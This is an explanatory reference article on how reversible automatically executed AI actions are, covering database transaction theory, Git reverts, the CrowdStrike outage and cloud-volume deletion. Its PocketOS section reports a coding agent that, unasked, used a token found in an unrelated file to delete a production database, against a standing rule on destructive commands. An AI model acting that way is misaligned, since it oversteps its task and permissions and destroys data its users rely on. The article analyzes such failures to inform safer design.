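# Reversibility and blast radius of automatically executed AI output

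## What it means to undo an automatic action

An *automated pipeline* is software that carries out what an AI system writes without a person checking it first. A language model produces a line of text, and a program confirms that the line has the right format and passes it to another service, the *execution target*, which acts on it. Reversibility concerns whether anyone can correct the effects afterwards, who can do so, and for how long. *Blast radius* concerns how far the harm spreads in the meantime.

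Actions taken by the same pipeline can differ in how easily they are undone. Suppose a company connects one model to five systems, using the same software and no human reviewer. The model merges a change into a code repository, deletes a storage volume in a cloud account, buys shares on an exchange, orders synthetic DNA from a supplier, and emails a customer. If all five actions were mistakes, a programmer could probably revert the code change with one command. The storage volume might be recoverable for some days, or it might already be gone. The seller of the shares would have the money, a courier would have the DNA, and the customer would have read the email.

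Automatically executing AI output may be dangerous because it removes the person who would have noticed the wrong volume name or the wrong address. Or the danger may come from effects that nobody can undo, in which case automation does little harm wherever a mistake is easy to reverse. Under the first explanation, the company should require human approval for all five targets; under the second, it should do so only for those where errors are hard to reverse. The dispute over whether such a pipeline is a tool or an agent depends partly on the same question. Nobody can settle it without an exact definition of undoing, which database engineers worked out decades before there were language models.

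### Gray's three kinds of action

In *The Transaction Concept* (1981), the database researcher Jim Gray defines a *transaction* as a group of actions that either all take effect or leave no trace. His examples come from banks, airlines and travel agents, not AI. In a bank transfer, for instance, a debit without the matching credit would be an error, so the system must do both or neither. A transaction ends when it *commits*, which makes its effects permanent, or *aborts*, which removes them.

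Gray divided the actions inside a transaction into three kinds. Nobody needs to undo an *unprotected* action, such as writing to a temporary file. The system can undo a *protected* action, such as an ordinary database update, and must do so if the transaction aborts. Nobody can undo a *real* action once it has happened. Gray's examples are operations on cash dispensers and airplane wings.

The system undoes protected actions with a log. It records the old and new values before or alongside each change. To abort, it works back through the log and restores the old values. Gray compared the log to the string that Theseus unwound in the Labyrinth. Theseus could follow the string back out, but doing so did not revive the Minotaur, which "was not a protected object".

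Restoring an old value can erase changes that others have made since. Suppose a warehouse holds 100 units, and one sale subtracts 10 and a second subtracts 5, leaving 85. If the first buyer cancels and the system restores the count to 100, the count no longer reflects the second sale. If the log records the change instead of the old value, the system can add 10 to 85 and get the correct count, 95. Gray knew of a commercial system that used this property of addition and subtraction, but he added that no one knew how far the technique would generalize. It may not help with most AI output, little of which consists of additions or subtractions.

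Real actions, such as dispensing cash, need different handling because a transaction can abort at any point before it commits. The account may lack the funds, the operator may cancel, or the machine may crash. If the dispenser releases the notes and the debit then fails, the system can restore the balance from the log but can't recover the notes. The system therefore writes the instruction to the dispenser into a list of deferred operations, commits the transaction, and only then carries out the instruction. Each instruction has a number, so if a crash forces the system to run through the list again, it can skip the ones already done.

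Deferring an action until the commit protects against any failure that appears before then, but not against a transaction that is valid in form and wrong in substance, such as a withdrawal of the right amount by the wrong person. Gray counted commitment itself among the real actions. After it, even a database update can no longer be aborted, and changing the result requires another transaction.

The moment of commit matters more in an automated pipeline. When a person read each draft and pressed the button, pressing it was in effect the commit. Without that person, the pipeline commits as soon as the output passes its format check, unless somebody builds in a delay or a *gate*, which is a check before an action runs that lets it through, blocks it or asks a person. Having a person press the button never guaranteed a correct action, though. Gray estimated that even on nearly perfect hardware,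 at least one transaction in a hundred would fail because of a data-entry or authorization error.

### Compensation and what it leaves behind

Gray called a later transaction that makes up for an earlier one a *compensating transaction*. For example, an employer who underpays someone pays the difference later rather than altering the original payment. Bookkeepers had long worked this way, leaving the mistaken entry in place and adding a correcting one. From here on, *restoration* means putting the earlier state back exactly, and *compensation* means making up for an action with a further one, without restoration. Any harm that remains after both is the *residue*.

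*A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) considers transactions that are committed "erroneously", meaning that the system found nothing wrong and the mistake came to light later, from outside. AI output that passes a format check typically causes the same problem. By the time the mistake is found, other transactions may have read the results and acted on them, and aborting each of those could set off a chain of further aborts. The paper proposes leaving the dependent transactions in place and running a compensating transaction that reverses the meaning of the mistaken one. The resulting state is consistent, but it may differ from the state that would have existed without the mistake.

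An everyday example is a customer who returns goods to a shop. The purchase may already have triggered an order to the supplier for new stock and put the customer on a mailing list. The shop can give a refund or store credit, but that alone doesn't cancel the supplier's order or remove the customer from the list. Whether the shop also does those things depends on its policy.

Gray gave the example of a travel agent who books a flight, a car and a hotel for a customer who then cancels. Each booking is a finished transaction with another company, so the agent cannot abort it and has to ask that company to cancel. Gray suggested that each step should return, when it completes, the name and details of the action that would compensate for it. The system would log these actions and run them if the trip was cancelled. Where no automatic remedy existed, the compensating transaction could send a person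 the message "Help, I can't handle this".

*Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) turned a similar arrangement into a general design for long-running transactions, which tie up data that shorter ones need. A *saga* is a long transaction rewritten as a sequence of small ones, with other transactions allowed to run in between. The database system guarantees that either every step completes or compensating transactions run to amend the steps already done. This guarantee depends on how good the compensating transactions are, and some steps have no adequate one.

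Gray later gave drilling a hole in a piece of metal, firing a missile and handing someone a dollar bill as examples of actions that cannot be undone, in *A Conversation with Jim Gray*, an interview with Dr. Dobb's. He could ask for the dollar back, but that would be a new action, and it would depend on the other person. In *Jim Gray at IBM* (2008), his former colleague Bruce Lindsay suggested how to compensate for the missile: "debit quantity on hand and send apologies". Lindsay also counted messages that leave the database system as real actions, so an email to a customer is one too, though its consequences are less serious than a missile's.

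### Five classes of reversibility

Gray's real actions range from a refundable payment to a fatal accident, so a company deciding what its pipeline may do unattended needs finer categories. In the preprint *Can You Undo It?* (November 2026), Waghmare and Sufi proposed five *Reversibility Classes* for the actions of AI agents, by which they mean AI systems that call on other software to act.

| Class | Name | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
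|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Nothing: the action changes no external state | Run without asking |
| R1 | Restorable | The actor can write back a recorded earlier state that no outsider has seen changed | Run, then notify |
| R2 | Compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a bounded cost | Ask, or draw on a pre-approved budget |
| R3 | Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort; the class also takes in changes to access, credentials, availability and physical state | Ask every time |
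| R4 | Irreversible | Nothing works: disclosure, destruction beyond recovery, or another effect that nobody can recall or compensate | Never run autonomously |

An action is R1 only if it meets all three conditions for exact restoration. A version history or a copy made before the action must contain the full prior state. The actor must be able to write that state back on its existing authority, without another person's help. No outside party can have seen, received or acted on the change. An action with an audit log of every change may meet the first condition but fail the other two.

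The second condition makes the class depend on the actor as well as the action. Suppose a pipeline deletes a file and the company's backup team can restore it in a minute. The deletion is restorable for a member of that team but R3 for the pipeline, which has to request the restore. *Undo authority*, the power to reverse an action, often belongs to someone other than whoever took the action, such as the backup team, the cloud provider or the exchange. It is easy to accidentally give a pipeline permission to delete but not to restore.

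The third condition concerns *disclosure*, meaning that someone outside has seen or received something. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can later delete the stored message, because deleting it does not erase what readers have learned. A change that only triggers a notification keeps the class it would have without the notification. They concede that a stricter reviewer would count the notification too, and the boundary still needs clearer guidance.

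Three further rules keep the scheme cautious. An action with several effects takes the class of its worst effect, so saving a file and mailing it to a journalist is R4. A tool the scheme does not recognize is R4 until somebody classifies it. An operator can lower an action's class by saving the prior state, but only if the system confirms the copy before the action runs. A copy of a private file does not make a payment or disclosure triggered by the same action reversible.

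R3 is the loosest of the five classes because it combines recovery that needs a human with whole categories of change, such as access rights, regardless of how those changes are actually recovered. Someone also has to assign the classes in advance, and the paper's experiments found exceptions to its draft labels. The paper warns against reading a class as a measure of severity. A compensable action can do serious harm before the compensation arrives, and the amount of harm depends on reach and time.

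### Reach and time

Kang (2025), in a presentation for the cloud company Amazon Web Services (AWS), defines blast radius as the maximum impact that a system might sustain in a failure. For an automatic action, it is the number of people, records, machines or dollars that the action can affect if it is wrong, before someone stops it. Designers can limit it in advance. AWS, in *What is a cell-based architecture?*, compares the method to dividing a ship's hull with bulkheads so that a breach floods only one compartment. A spending limit on a trading account and a cap on recipients per email also limit blast radius, whether or not the action is reversible.

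Two periods begin when an automatic action runs. The *undo window* is the time during which somebody can still cancel or reverse the action. It often comes from a deliberate design such as *soft delete*, in which a service hides data for a set period before destroying it. The *detection time* is how long it takes someone to notice that the action was wrong. Restoration works only if the detection time plus the time needed to carry out the undo is shorter than the window. Data deleted with a seven-day window can be restored on day three but not on day eight, even if the deletion is still labeled reversible.

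Detection time here starts with the automatic action, because a faulty code change can sit unused for weeks while the time left to undo it runs down. Companies that track incidents usually start counting later. In O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale*, a chapter on site reliability engineering (the work of keeping online services running), time to detect begins when customers are first affected, which suits outages better than automatic actions.

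Noticing a fault does not end the harm, but responders can end the harm before they complete the repair. InfoQ (2026) quotes two Google engineers who separate the time it takes to "stop the pain" from the time it takes to finish the full fix. In Google Cloud's walkthrough of a simulated outage, the responders begin with a standard move such as rolling back, restarting or steering traffic away from the fault, and look for the cause afterwards. Any assessment of a mistake's impact should therefore count stopping the harm and undoing it separately.

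### An account of loss

The following sum is this reference's own bookkeeping and comes from none of the works named above:

loss = (harm per minute × minutes until stopped) + cost of undoing + residue

The minutes until stopped are the detection time plus the time taken to halt the harm. The cost of undoing covers staff time, fees, and any compensation the company pays. The residue line includes only lasting harm not already counted in the first term, to avoid double counting.

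Two invented mistakes show how the terms trade off. In the first, a pipeline merges a code change that makes an online shop refuse some foreign cards, losing the shop $50 a minute in sales. Nobody notices for ten hours, and reverting the change takes another five minutes. In the second, a pipeline emails one customer's price quotation to a rival customer. The harm doesn't grow over time, but the company can only apologize, and it values the damage to the relationship at $2,000.

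| | Code change, restorable | Email, irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per minute | $50 | $0 |
| Minutes until stopped | 605 | does not matter |
| Cost of undoing | $150 | $150 |
| Residue | $0 | $2,000 |
| Loss | $30,400 | $2,150 |

The reversible mistake, a faulty code change, costs about fourteen times as much as the irreversible one, but this ranking depends on how quickly somebody notices the change. Setting 50 × minutes + 150 equal to 2,150 gives 40 minutes, so the two mistakes cost the same if somebody notices the faulty change after 35 minutes and spends five reverting it. If they notice it sooner, the code change costs less.

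Reach can reverse the comparison again. If the pipeline sends 5,000 such emails in one batch, each with a different customer's quotation, the residual harm at $2,000 each is $10 million, and noticing the error a second later prevents none of it. If it sends one a minute, the harm grows by $2,000 a minute and early detection prevents a great deal of it. Detection time therefore matters for irreversible actions too, if the pipeline repeats them and someone can stop it partway.

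The sum is only a rough estimate of real losses. Harm seldom grows at a steady rate, because other people and programs build on a wrong result the longer it stands, as the shop's supplier did in the example of the returned goods. Some harms can't be meaningfully priced. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of its handbook on reliability, lists lost trust and damage to reputation among the effects of a service failure that are very hard to measure. A dollar figure for a shipment of dangerous DNA would be close to meaningless. The sum also covers a single mistake that has already happened, not how often mistakes happen. A human reviewer helps mainly by lowering that frequency, catching some errors before they run, while reversibility reduces the harm from the errors that get through.

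### Six questions for each case

Blast radius depends on the harm done per minute, the harm that remains after the action is undone, and the limits each operator sets. The rest of the analysis depends on six questions, which apply equally to a code repository, a cloud account, an exchange, a DNA supplier and a mailbox.

1. Does anyone keep the prior state? A complete copy is the starting point for restoration. A record that a change took place is not enough.
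2. Who has undo authority? It may be the pipeline, a colleague, the company that runs the target, or nobody. Where it is an outsider, that outsider's rules decide the matter.
3. How long is the undo window? Some windows are a fixed number of days. Others close with an event, such as a buyer accepting a price or a parcel leaving a building.
4. How long is detection? The figure to compare with the window is the time that detection takes when no person watched the action run.
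5. What does undoing cost? Staff hours and fees count, and so does any later work that a restoration would overwrite.
6. What residue remains? This covers what outsiders have learned, what they have done as a result, and any physical thing now in someone else's hands.

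## A code change that is reverted

Programmers keep their code in a repository, which holds the current files and a record of earlier versions. With Git, the program that manages most repositories, anyone with access can restore last week's version with a short command. Whether that repairs a mistake depends on what colleagues, servers and customers have done with the change in the meantime.

### From merge to deployment

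An AI coding agent is a program in which a language model edits files and runs commands. It usually proposes its work as a *pull request*, a set of changes that waits for approval. Merging it adds the changes to the main branch, the version the whole team builds on. In many companies, merging also starts the *deployment*, in which servers test the new version, build it and install it on the machines that customers use. If software also approves the pull request, nobody reads the change before it reaches customers.

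*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with the help of AI. Over the study, which ran to April 2026, the share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewer checked rose from about 19% to about 84%. Late in the period, the company began approving some changes automatically.

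That company paid for unlimited AI tools, so it may be ahead of most. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations with AI projects and finds a smaller gap. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. By June 2026, reviewers also wrote about a third as many comments per thousand lines of AI-assisted code as they had on code in early 2024.

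A pull request's author can read the change and merge it without a reviewer. The 32% of pull requests without human review at the company is therefore an upper limit on the share that went through without a human decision.

### Revert and reset

Git records each change as a *commit*, a snapshot of the files with a pointer to the commit before it. It computes each commit's identifier from its contents, including that pointer, so altering an old commit changes the identifiers of all later commits. A *branch* is a label on the newest commit in a chain, and it moves forward when someone adds another.

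The command *git revert* adds a new commit that undoes an old one. If the agent inserted three lines and deleted one, the revert deletes the three and restores the one. The files can return exactly to their earlier state, but the history keeps both commits.

The command *git reset* moves the branch label back to an earlier commit, so the branch's history no longer shows the mistake. A *soft* reset doesn't change the files on disk or the *staging area*, where Git holds the changes selected for the next commit. A *hard* reset overwrites both with the older versions.

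Either command works on a private copy. On a shared branch, colleagues may already have downloaded the mistaken commit and built on it. Moving the server's branch back requires a *force push*, an upload that replaces the server's history. GitHub warns in *Removing sensitive data from a repository* that a force push may overwrite existing work. A colleague who still has the old history can also bring the mistake back with their next upload. A revert avoids both problems because it only adds to the history, and everyone receives it with their next ordinary update.

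After a merge is reverted, Git still counts the merged commits as part of the main branch. If the agent then repairs its work on the old branch and merges again, Git brings in the repair but not the original work that the revert removed, unless someone reverts the revert first.

### When a colleague has kept working

Waghmare and Sufi tested how well such commands restore a repository after an agent has committed a change. They compared the branch position, the staging area, the files, and the markers Git writes when a merge has started but is not yet committed. After an ordinary commit, a soft reset restored everything they measured in both test repositories.

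When the agent's commit had completed a pending merge, the soft reset restored the branch, the staging area and the files, but not the markers Git uses to record that a merge is under way. This was again true in both repositories. Without the markers, the next commit would store the combined files as ordinary work, with no link to the branch being merged.

The undo failed in a worse way when a colleague had committed after the agent. The undo command moved the branch back one commit from the newest, which was now the colleague's. In both repositories, this removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's mistake in place, although the colleague's file survived on disk. Checking that the newest commit was still the agent's prevented this. The undo then did not run, which kept the colleague's work but left the mistake for someone to deal with. Running *git revert* with the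 identifier of the mistaken commit also avoids undoing the wrong commit.

The same problem affects single files. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit four text files, let a second writer change them, and then tried to undo the agent's edits. Restoring a saved copy of the whole file erased the second writer's work in all four, even when the two edits were in different paragraphs.

A *three-way merge* did better. It compares the saved original, the agent's version and the current version, and treats any difference between the last two as someone else's work. When the edits were in separate paragraphs, it removed the agent's change and kept the later one in all four files. When both writers had changed the same line, it changed nothing and left the choice to a person. *Git revert* uses the same kind of comparison, so it also stops with a conflict when later edits overlap the ones being reverted.

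These small local tests, with edits made one after another, show that such failures can happen, but not how often. They imply that a mistake takes more work to undo the longer it goes unnoticed.

### How often people revert AI-written code

Two 2026 studies of AI agents' code suggest that people revert it about as often as human code, with differences between agents. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, compared the revert rates of commits in public projects:

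| Agent | AI commits reverted | Human commits reverted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% |
| OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% |

One suggested explanation for OpenHands's worse results is that people use it more in new projects, where experiments are common. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) tracked 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days after each merge. People reverted work by OpenAI's agent Codex at about half the rate for human work, and work by another agent, Devin, at about 1.3 times the human rate. The rates for Claude Code, Copilot and Cursor did not differ measurably from the human rate.

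A low revert rate is weak evidence that the code is good, because a revert happens only if someone notices a fault and chooses to undo the change instead of writing a fix. At the company that He and colleagues studied, reverts declined slightly as a share of all pull requests while human review was shrinking. The researchers read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they add that people may use AI for safer changes and that revert counts miss many defects. Reverts can also create more work even when the rate is steady. At this company, revert pull requests per developer rose about 1.4-fold because developers were merging so much more.

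The evidence on faults that appear slowly is mixed. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) finds that code written with AI isn't much less stable at first but needs more follow-up changes over 30 and 90 days and takes longer to settle. *Not All Agents Are Equal* found less rewriting per changed line for Claude Code than for humans. Even if a fault takes weeks to appear, Git can still revert the code, because commits on the main branch don't expire, but the data that the code changed may not be recoverable by then.

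### What a revert cannot reach

A revert changes files in a repository. Servers keep running the faulty version until a new deployment replaces it, and the revert does not undo changes that version has already made to a database or recall anything it has sent elsewhere.

Suppose an online shop stores customers' delivery notes in a column of its orders table. An agent finds no code in the repository that reads the column, because the warehouse packing screen that displays the notes is part of a different program. The agent writes a change that removes the notes from the checkout page and adds a script to delete the column when the new version deploys. The tests pass and the pipeline merges the change.

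| Time | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The pipeline merges the change | The column holds 40,000 notes |
| 14:04 | The new version goes live | The script deletes the column and every note in it |
| 14:11 | A packer reports blank notes | No change |
| 14:14 | A programmer runs *git revert* | No change |
| 14:20 | The old version is live again | The column is still missing, so the checkout fails when it tries to save a note |
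| 14:25 | The checkout works again | A programmer has added an empty column |
| 17:00 | No change | Staff have reloaded the notes from the 02:00 backup |

The revert restored the old code after 20 minutes. It also removed the deletion script from the repository, but the script had already run, so this did not restore the column. For five minutes the revert made things worse, because the old code needed the missing column. If customers leave 30 notes an hour, the backup lacks about 360 notes from the twelve hours before the deletion, and staff would have to ask those customers for them again.

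In Waghmare and Sufi's tests of an agent's database tool, each update had already committed by the time the tool returned, so a later rollback command had no open transaction to undo.

The shop could have avoided the loss by splitting the change into two releases. The first would have stopped using the column but left it in place, and the second would have deleted it some weeks later. The packer's report would have arrived well before the deletion, when reverting the code would still have been enough to undo the change.

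Leaked passwords and access keys need more than a revert. If an agent writes a cloud access key into a file and pushes it to a public repository, a revert removes the key from the latest version but leaves it readable in the earlier commit. GitHub tells users to revoke or replace the key first, so that it no longer gives access, and says this may be enough to solve the problem. Removing the key from the history as well means coordinating with everyone who has made a full copy of the repository.

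*Remove Committed Secrets in Github*, from Gardener, an open-source project for running computer clusters, explains that removing a secret from a repository's history isn't enough, because anyone who has already checked out the repository has the secret on their own computer. Rewriting the history also changes commit identifiers and can disrupt open pull requests.

Revoking a leaked key compensates for the disclosure but does not reverse it. The key remains disclosed but becomes useless because its issuer can stop accepting it. A customer's home address in a test file cannot be invalidated this way. Revoking a key also does not undo what a stranger has already done with it, so revoking it quickly matters more than cleaning the repository quickly.

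A mistake spreads further when it is published in a *package*, a piece of code that other programmers download from a public registry and build into their own software. If an automated pipeline publishes a faulty version, the publisher can often withdraw it from the registry, which stops new downloads. The publisher can also issue a corrected version and a warning, but companies that have already installed the faulty version will keep running it until they replace it themselves.

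### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike shows the same limit on a much larger scale. The update was automated but involved no AI. CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches Windows computers for attacks, and the company regularly sends it small configuration files describing new threats. These files are separate from the product's AI models, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024).

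Before CrowdStrike publishes such a file, a program called the Content Validator checks it. On 19 July 2024 a bug in the validator let a faulty file through. The company had also relied on a stress test from March and on four earlier files of the same type that had caused no trouble. It released the file at 04:09 UTC and reverted it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. In *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than one percent of the total and an average of about 109,000 for each minute the file was available.

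Withdrawing the file protected every computer that had not yet received it, but the others already had it on their disks. When Falcon loaded the file, it tried to read memory outside the permitted range, and Windows crashed. A machine that crashed again after each restart could not stay online long enough to download the good version.

CrowdStrike's customer alert, *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024), therefore began with restarting the machine, preferably on a wired connection, which reaches the internet faster than Wi-Fi. If the machine crashed again, someone had to start it in Safe Mode, a minimal form of Windows, delete the faulty file by hand and restart. Machines with encrypted disks could also require a recovery key. Customers could attach a cloud machine's disk to a healthy machine and delete the file there, or return the whole disk to a snapshot from before 04:09. Restoring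 the snapshot would also discard anything saved since, just as restoring a whole file erased later edits in Waghmare and Sufi's tests.

CrowdStrike could remove the file from its own servers with one action, but the people who ran the crashed machines had to do most of the repairs. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of Windows sensors were back online on 24 July, five days after the update, and about 99% on 29 July. These are percentages of all sensors online before the update, including those on machines that never crashed, so recovery among the crashed machines was probably slower.

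Releasing the update to a small group first would have limited the harm more than withdrawing it faster. CrowdStrike already released new versions of the Falcon software in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind, but it did not release configuration files in stages. After the outage, the company promised to send them first to a small group, in a *canary* deployment, and then to progressively larger ones. If a first group of one percent had crashed and CrowdStrike had stopped there, about 85,000 machines would have needed repair.

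### The six questions for a code change

On Waghmare and Sufi's scale, a merge can be R1 (restorable) if it changes only files in a private repository, or R4 if it also deletes data or publishes a secret. The answers below therefore separate the code from its effects elsewhere.

| Question | The code | Its effects elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Who keeps the prior state? | Git, in the repository and in colleagues' copies | Whoever made a backup before the change, if anyone did |
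| Who has undo authority? | Anyone with permission to merge, which may include the pipeline | The database administrator, the issuer of a leaked key, or the owner of each machine |
| How long is the undo window? | No fixed limit, though later edits make a clean revert harder | As long as the backup lasts; none for a secret that someone has read |
| How long is detection? | Minutes if the fault breaks something visible, weeks if the code sits unused | Longer if the damage appears in someone else's program |
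| What does undoing cost? | A command and a new deployment, plus staff time if later edits conflict | Anything from re-entering notes to repairing machines by hand |
| What residue remains? | Two extra entries in the history | Lost records, copied secrets and the time that people could not work |

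## A cloud volume that is deleted

A company that rents computing from a cloud provider often keeps its database on a *volume*, a virtual disk that the provider stores and the company's servers read and write. Unlike Git, which keeps earlier versions of the code, a volume holds only the current data. Recovering a deleted volume therefore depends on copies that the customer or the provider made beforehand, and on who can still access them.

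Programs manage volumes through the provider's *API*, an interface that accepts instructions from other software. Each request carries a *token*, a secret string that proves the sender is authorized. The provider checks the token, so a request has the same effect whether an administrator, a script or an AI agent sends it.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Crane, described the loss of its database in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (2026). On the afternoon of Friday 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's *staging environment*, a copy of the service for testing. When the agent found login credentials that did not match, it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume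 at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

The agent needed a token to do this, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent Railway a single request to delete the volume, and Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. The volume held the production database, the live data that PocketOS's customers relied on. Railway's API did not require confirmation, and deleting the volume also deleted its backups.

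Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he says Railway never warned him that the token could also delete volumes. The task concerned only a test environment, but the blast radius depended on the scope of the token, which covered the whole account.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the model wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. Crane calls this a confession, but the model wrote it after the deletion, so it is weak evidence of what caused the request. The model also quoted a standing rule against running destructive Git commands unless the user requests them. Such a rule can influence what a model writes, but no software checks the output against it before the request goes out.

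Some reports put the deletion a day later, on 25 April. Leib (2026), in the ABC News article *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, implies this date by describing the Sunday of that weekend as the day after the incident. Crane's post, dated 25 April, places the deletion on the previous afternoon. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and the AI Incident Database both give 24 April.

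Crane alerted Railway's chief executive and its head of solutions within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, he wrote, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. The newest backup he could reach was three months old, so PocketOS restored it and resumed service with a three-month gap in its data.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their cars and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment processor, Stripe, was still billing newer customers whose accounts no longer existed in the database, and Crane expected that mismatch to take weeks to clean up.

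### What Railway had kept

Abdelwahab, a Railway engineer, gives the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He agrees with Crane about the request and the token. He writes that the request was properly authenticated and that the API carried it out as it would have for a deployment script.

Crane says every Railway token had full authority, but Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, including tokens limited to a single project or to a single environment within it. He concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave too much access. Railway would presumably have refused to delete a production volume if the token had been limited to staging.

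According to Abdelwahab, customers who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. Railway had warned in *Manage Volumes with the Public API* that the API command would "permanently delete the volume and all its data".

The undo window thus covered only deletions made through the website, which also required confirmation. Deletions requested by a program had neither protection, even if the program was an automated pipeline that no person was watching.

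Railway recovered the data about two days after the deletion. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team restored PocketOS's backups within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane, and Leib reports that Crane gave the same figure. Leib places Crane's announcement of the recovery on the Sunday, while Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces a message from him dated 27 April. Nearly all of the delay was spent establishing that recovery was possible and reaching someone who could do it.

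Crane had believed that the backups were gone because Railway stored them on the same volume. Abdelwahab says the deletion only made them look unavailable in the dashboard. He says Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, including those who have not set up backups, but he does not specify which copy his colleagues used. The customer could not see or restore either copy. On Waghmare and Sufi's scale the deletion was R3 (hard to recover), though Railway had documented it as irreversible (R4).

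After the incident, Railway changed the API so that every volume deletion is a soft delete lasting 48 hours, and it now delays deletion of the backups too. A reply to sungkhum in the Railway support forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* confirms that the API and the dashboard now have the same grace period.

### The same call eleven days earlier

Another Railway customer had already lost a production volume through the same API call. In *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a forum thread about a deletion on 13 April, the customer explained that two volumes were attached at the same place and the database would not start. The customer wrote, "I deleted one of the volumes", but it was the wrong one.

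The poster writes in the first person, which suggests that a human made this mistake. The thread does not mention an AI agent, but one could have been involved, since people also write "I" about work they have done with a tool.

A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard, and did not offer to recover the data. Railway's forum software later marked the thread as solved because nobody had added to it. The customer had also opened a duplicate thread, *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), which received no replies and which the customer marked as solved. Neither thread records whether the customer got the data back.

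If Railway keeps disaster backups for every customer, it may have had a copy of this volume as well. But a support reply in umvision's earlier thread, *Data Loss*, said that Railway keeps no copies beyond those made with its backup feature, which is hard to reconcile with Abdelwahab's account. The company may have changed its practice, support staff may not have known about the disaster backups, or Railway may have reserved them for its own failures. PocketOS had the chief executive's attention and a post with more than 6.8 million views. No one has shown that these decided the outcome, but a customer planning for a mistake can't count on having either.

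The two deletions are good evidence that the missing undo window was dangerous no matter who sent the request. Railway's staff had told one customer that there was no such window eleven days before the PocketOS agent deleted a volume, and the company added one only after that deletion.

### What 48 hours can and cannot save

Under Railway's present system, nobody can attach a deleted volume or read its files during the 48 hours, according to a reply from Railway's support bot in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*. Railway emails the workspace's administrators a link that cancels the deletion and returns the volume to its earlier state. An agent that can delete a volume may therefore still need a person to restore it, although Abdelwahab writes that the API now offers an undo too.

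PocketOS noticed its loss within ten minutes, so a 48-hour window would have been ample. That window can be too short for a volume that nobody uses every day. If an agent deletes an accounting archive at six on a Friday evening, the window closes at six on Sunday, before the accountants return to work. In that case, the email to the administrators matters more than the length of the window, because it can help them notice the deletion sooner.

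Soft delete can also confuse people who meant to delete something. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a Railway user reports trying to delete a volume five times. Each attempt returned a success message that did not mention the 48-hour delay, and the volume was still there afterward. The volume was no longer attached to any service, so it did not appear in the dashboard, and the user could not see or cancel the pending deletion there. An agent that receives the same message might look for another way to delete the volume.

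A waiting period is *mandatory* if nobody holding the customer's credentials can skip it. Before April, Railway's waiting period was easy to skip through the API. Wiping a volume, which empties it without deleting it, may still be a way to skip it. In *Production Data Loss*, muckenhammer-create (2026) reported accidentally replacing a database volume in May, and was offered the 48-hour window only if they had deleted the old volume rather than wiped it.

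Other providers may offer no recovery window. *Delete a volume*, a page in Akamai's API documentation, warns that the action "cannot be undone". Deletion also stops the charges for the volume, which gives a customer a reason to want it done at once. An agent connected to both providers has two commands with almost the same name and very different consequences.

### Copies kept somewhere else

Soft delete protects against the removal of a whole volume, but not against a program that damages the data and leaves the volume in place. To recover from this, a customer needs older copies of the data. Railway's guide *Back Up and Restore Postgres* describes three kinds for the database program Postgres.

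A *snapshot* records the state of the volume at one moment. Railway's snapshots are incremental, so each one takes up space only for data it does not share with the others. Railway keeps daily snapshots for six days, weekly ones for a month and monthly ones for three months. *Point-in-time recovery* keeps a full copy of the database and a running log of every later change, much like Gray's log. To restore the database, Railway loads the copy and replays the log up to any chosen moment in roughly the past four weeks. A *logical dump* is a file of the exported database that the customer can store with another company.

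| Protection | Mistake it can undo | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| Soft delete | Deletion of the volume, for 48 hours | Bad changes to the data, or a deletion noticed too late |
| Snapshot | Bad changes, back to the last snapshot | Wiping the volume, which also deletes its snapshots |
| Point-in-time recovery | Bad changes, back to a chosen moment | Anything that happened before the customer switched it on |
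| Dump stored elsewhere | Loss of the volume or the whole project | Changes made since the last dump |

A company that relies on a nightly dump can lose up to a day of work. Point-in-time recovery would lose far less after a bad change to the data, but Railway advises customers in its guide that only dumps held elsewhere survive the deletion of a volume or project. The guide does not recommend relying on the disaster backups that saved PocketOS.

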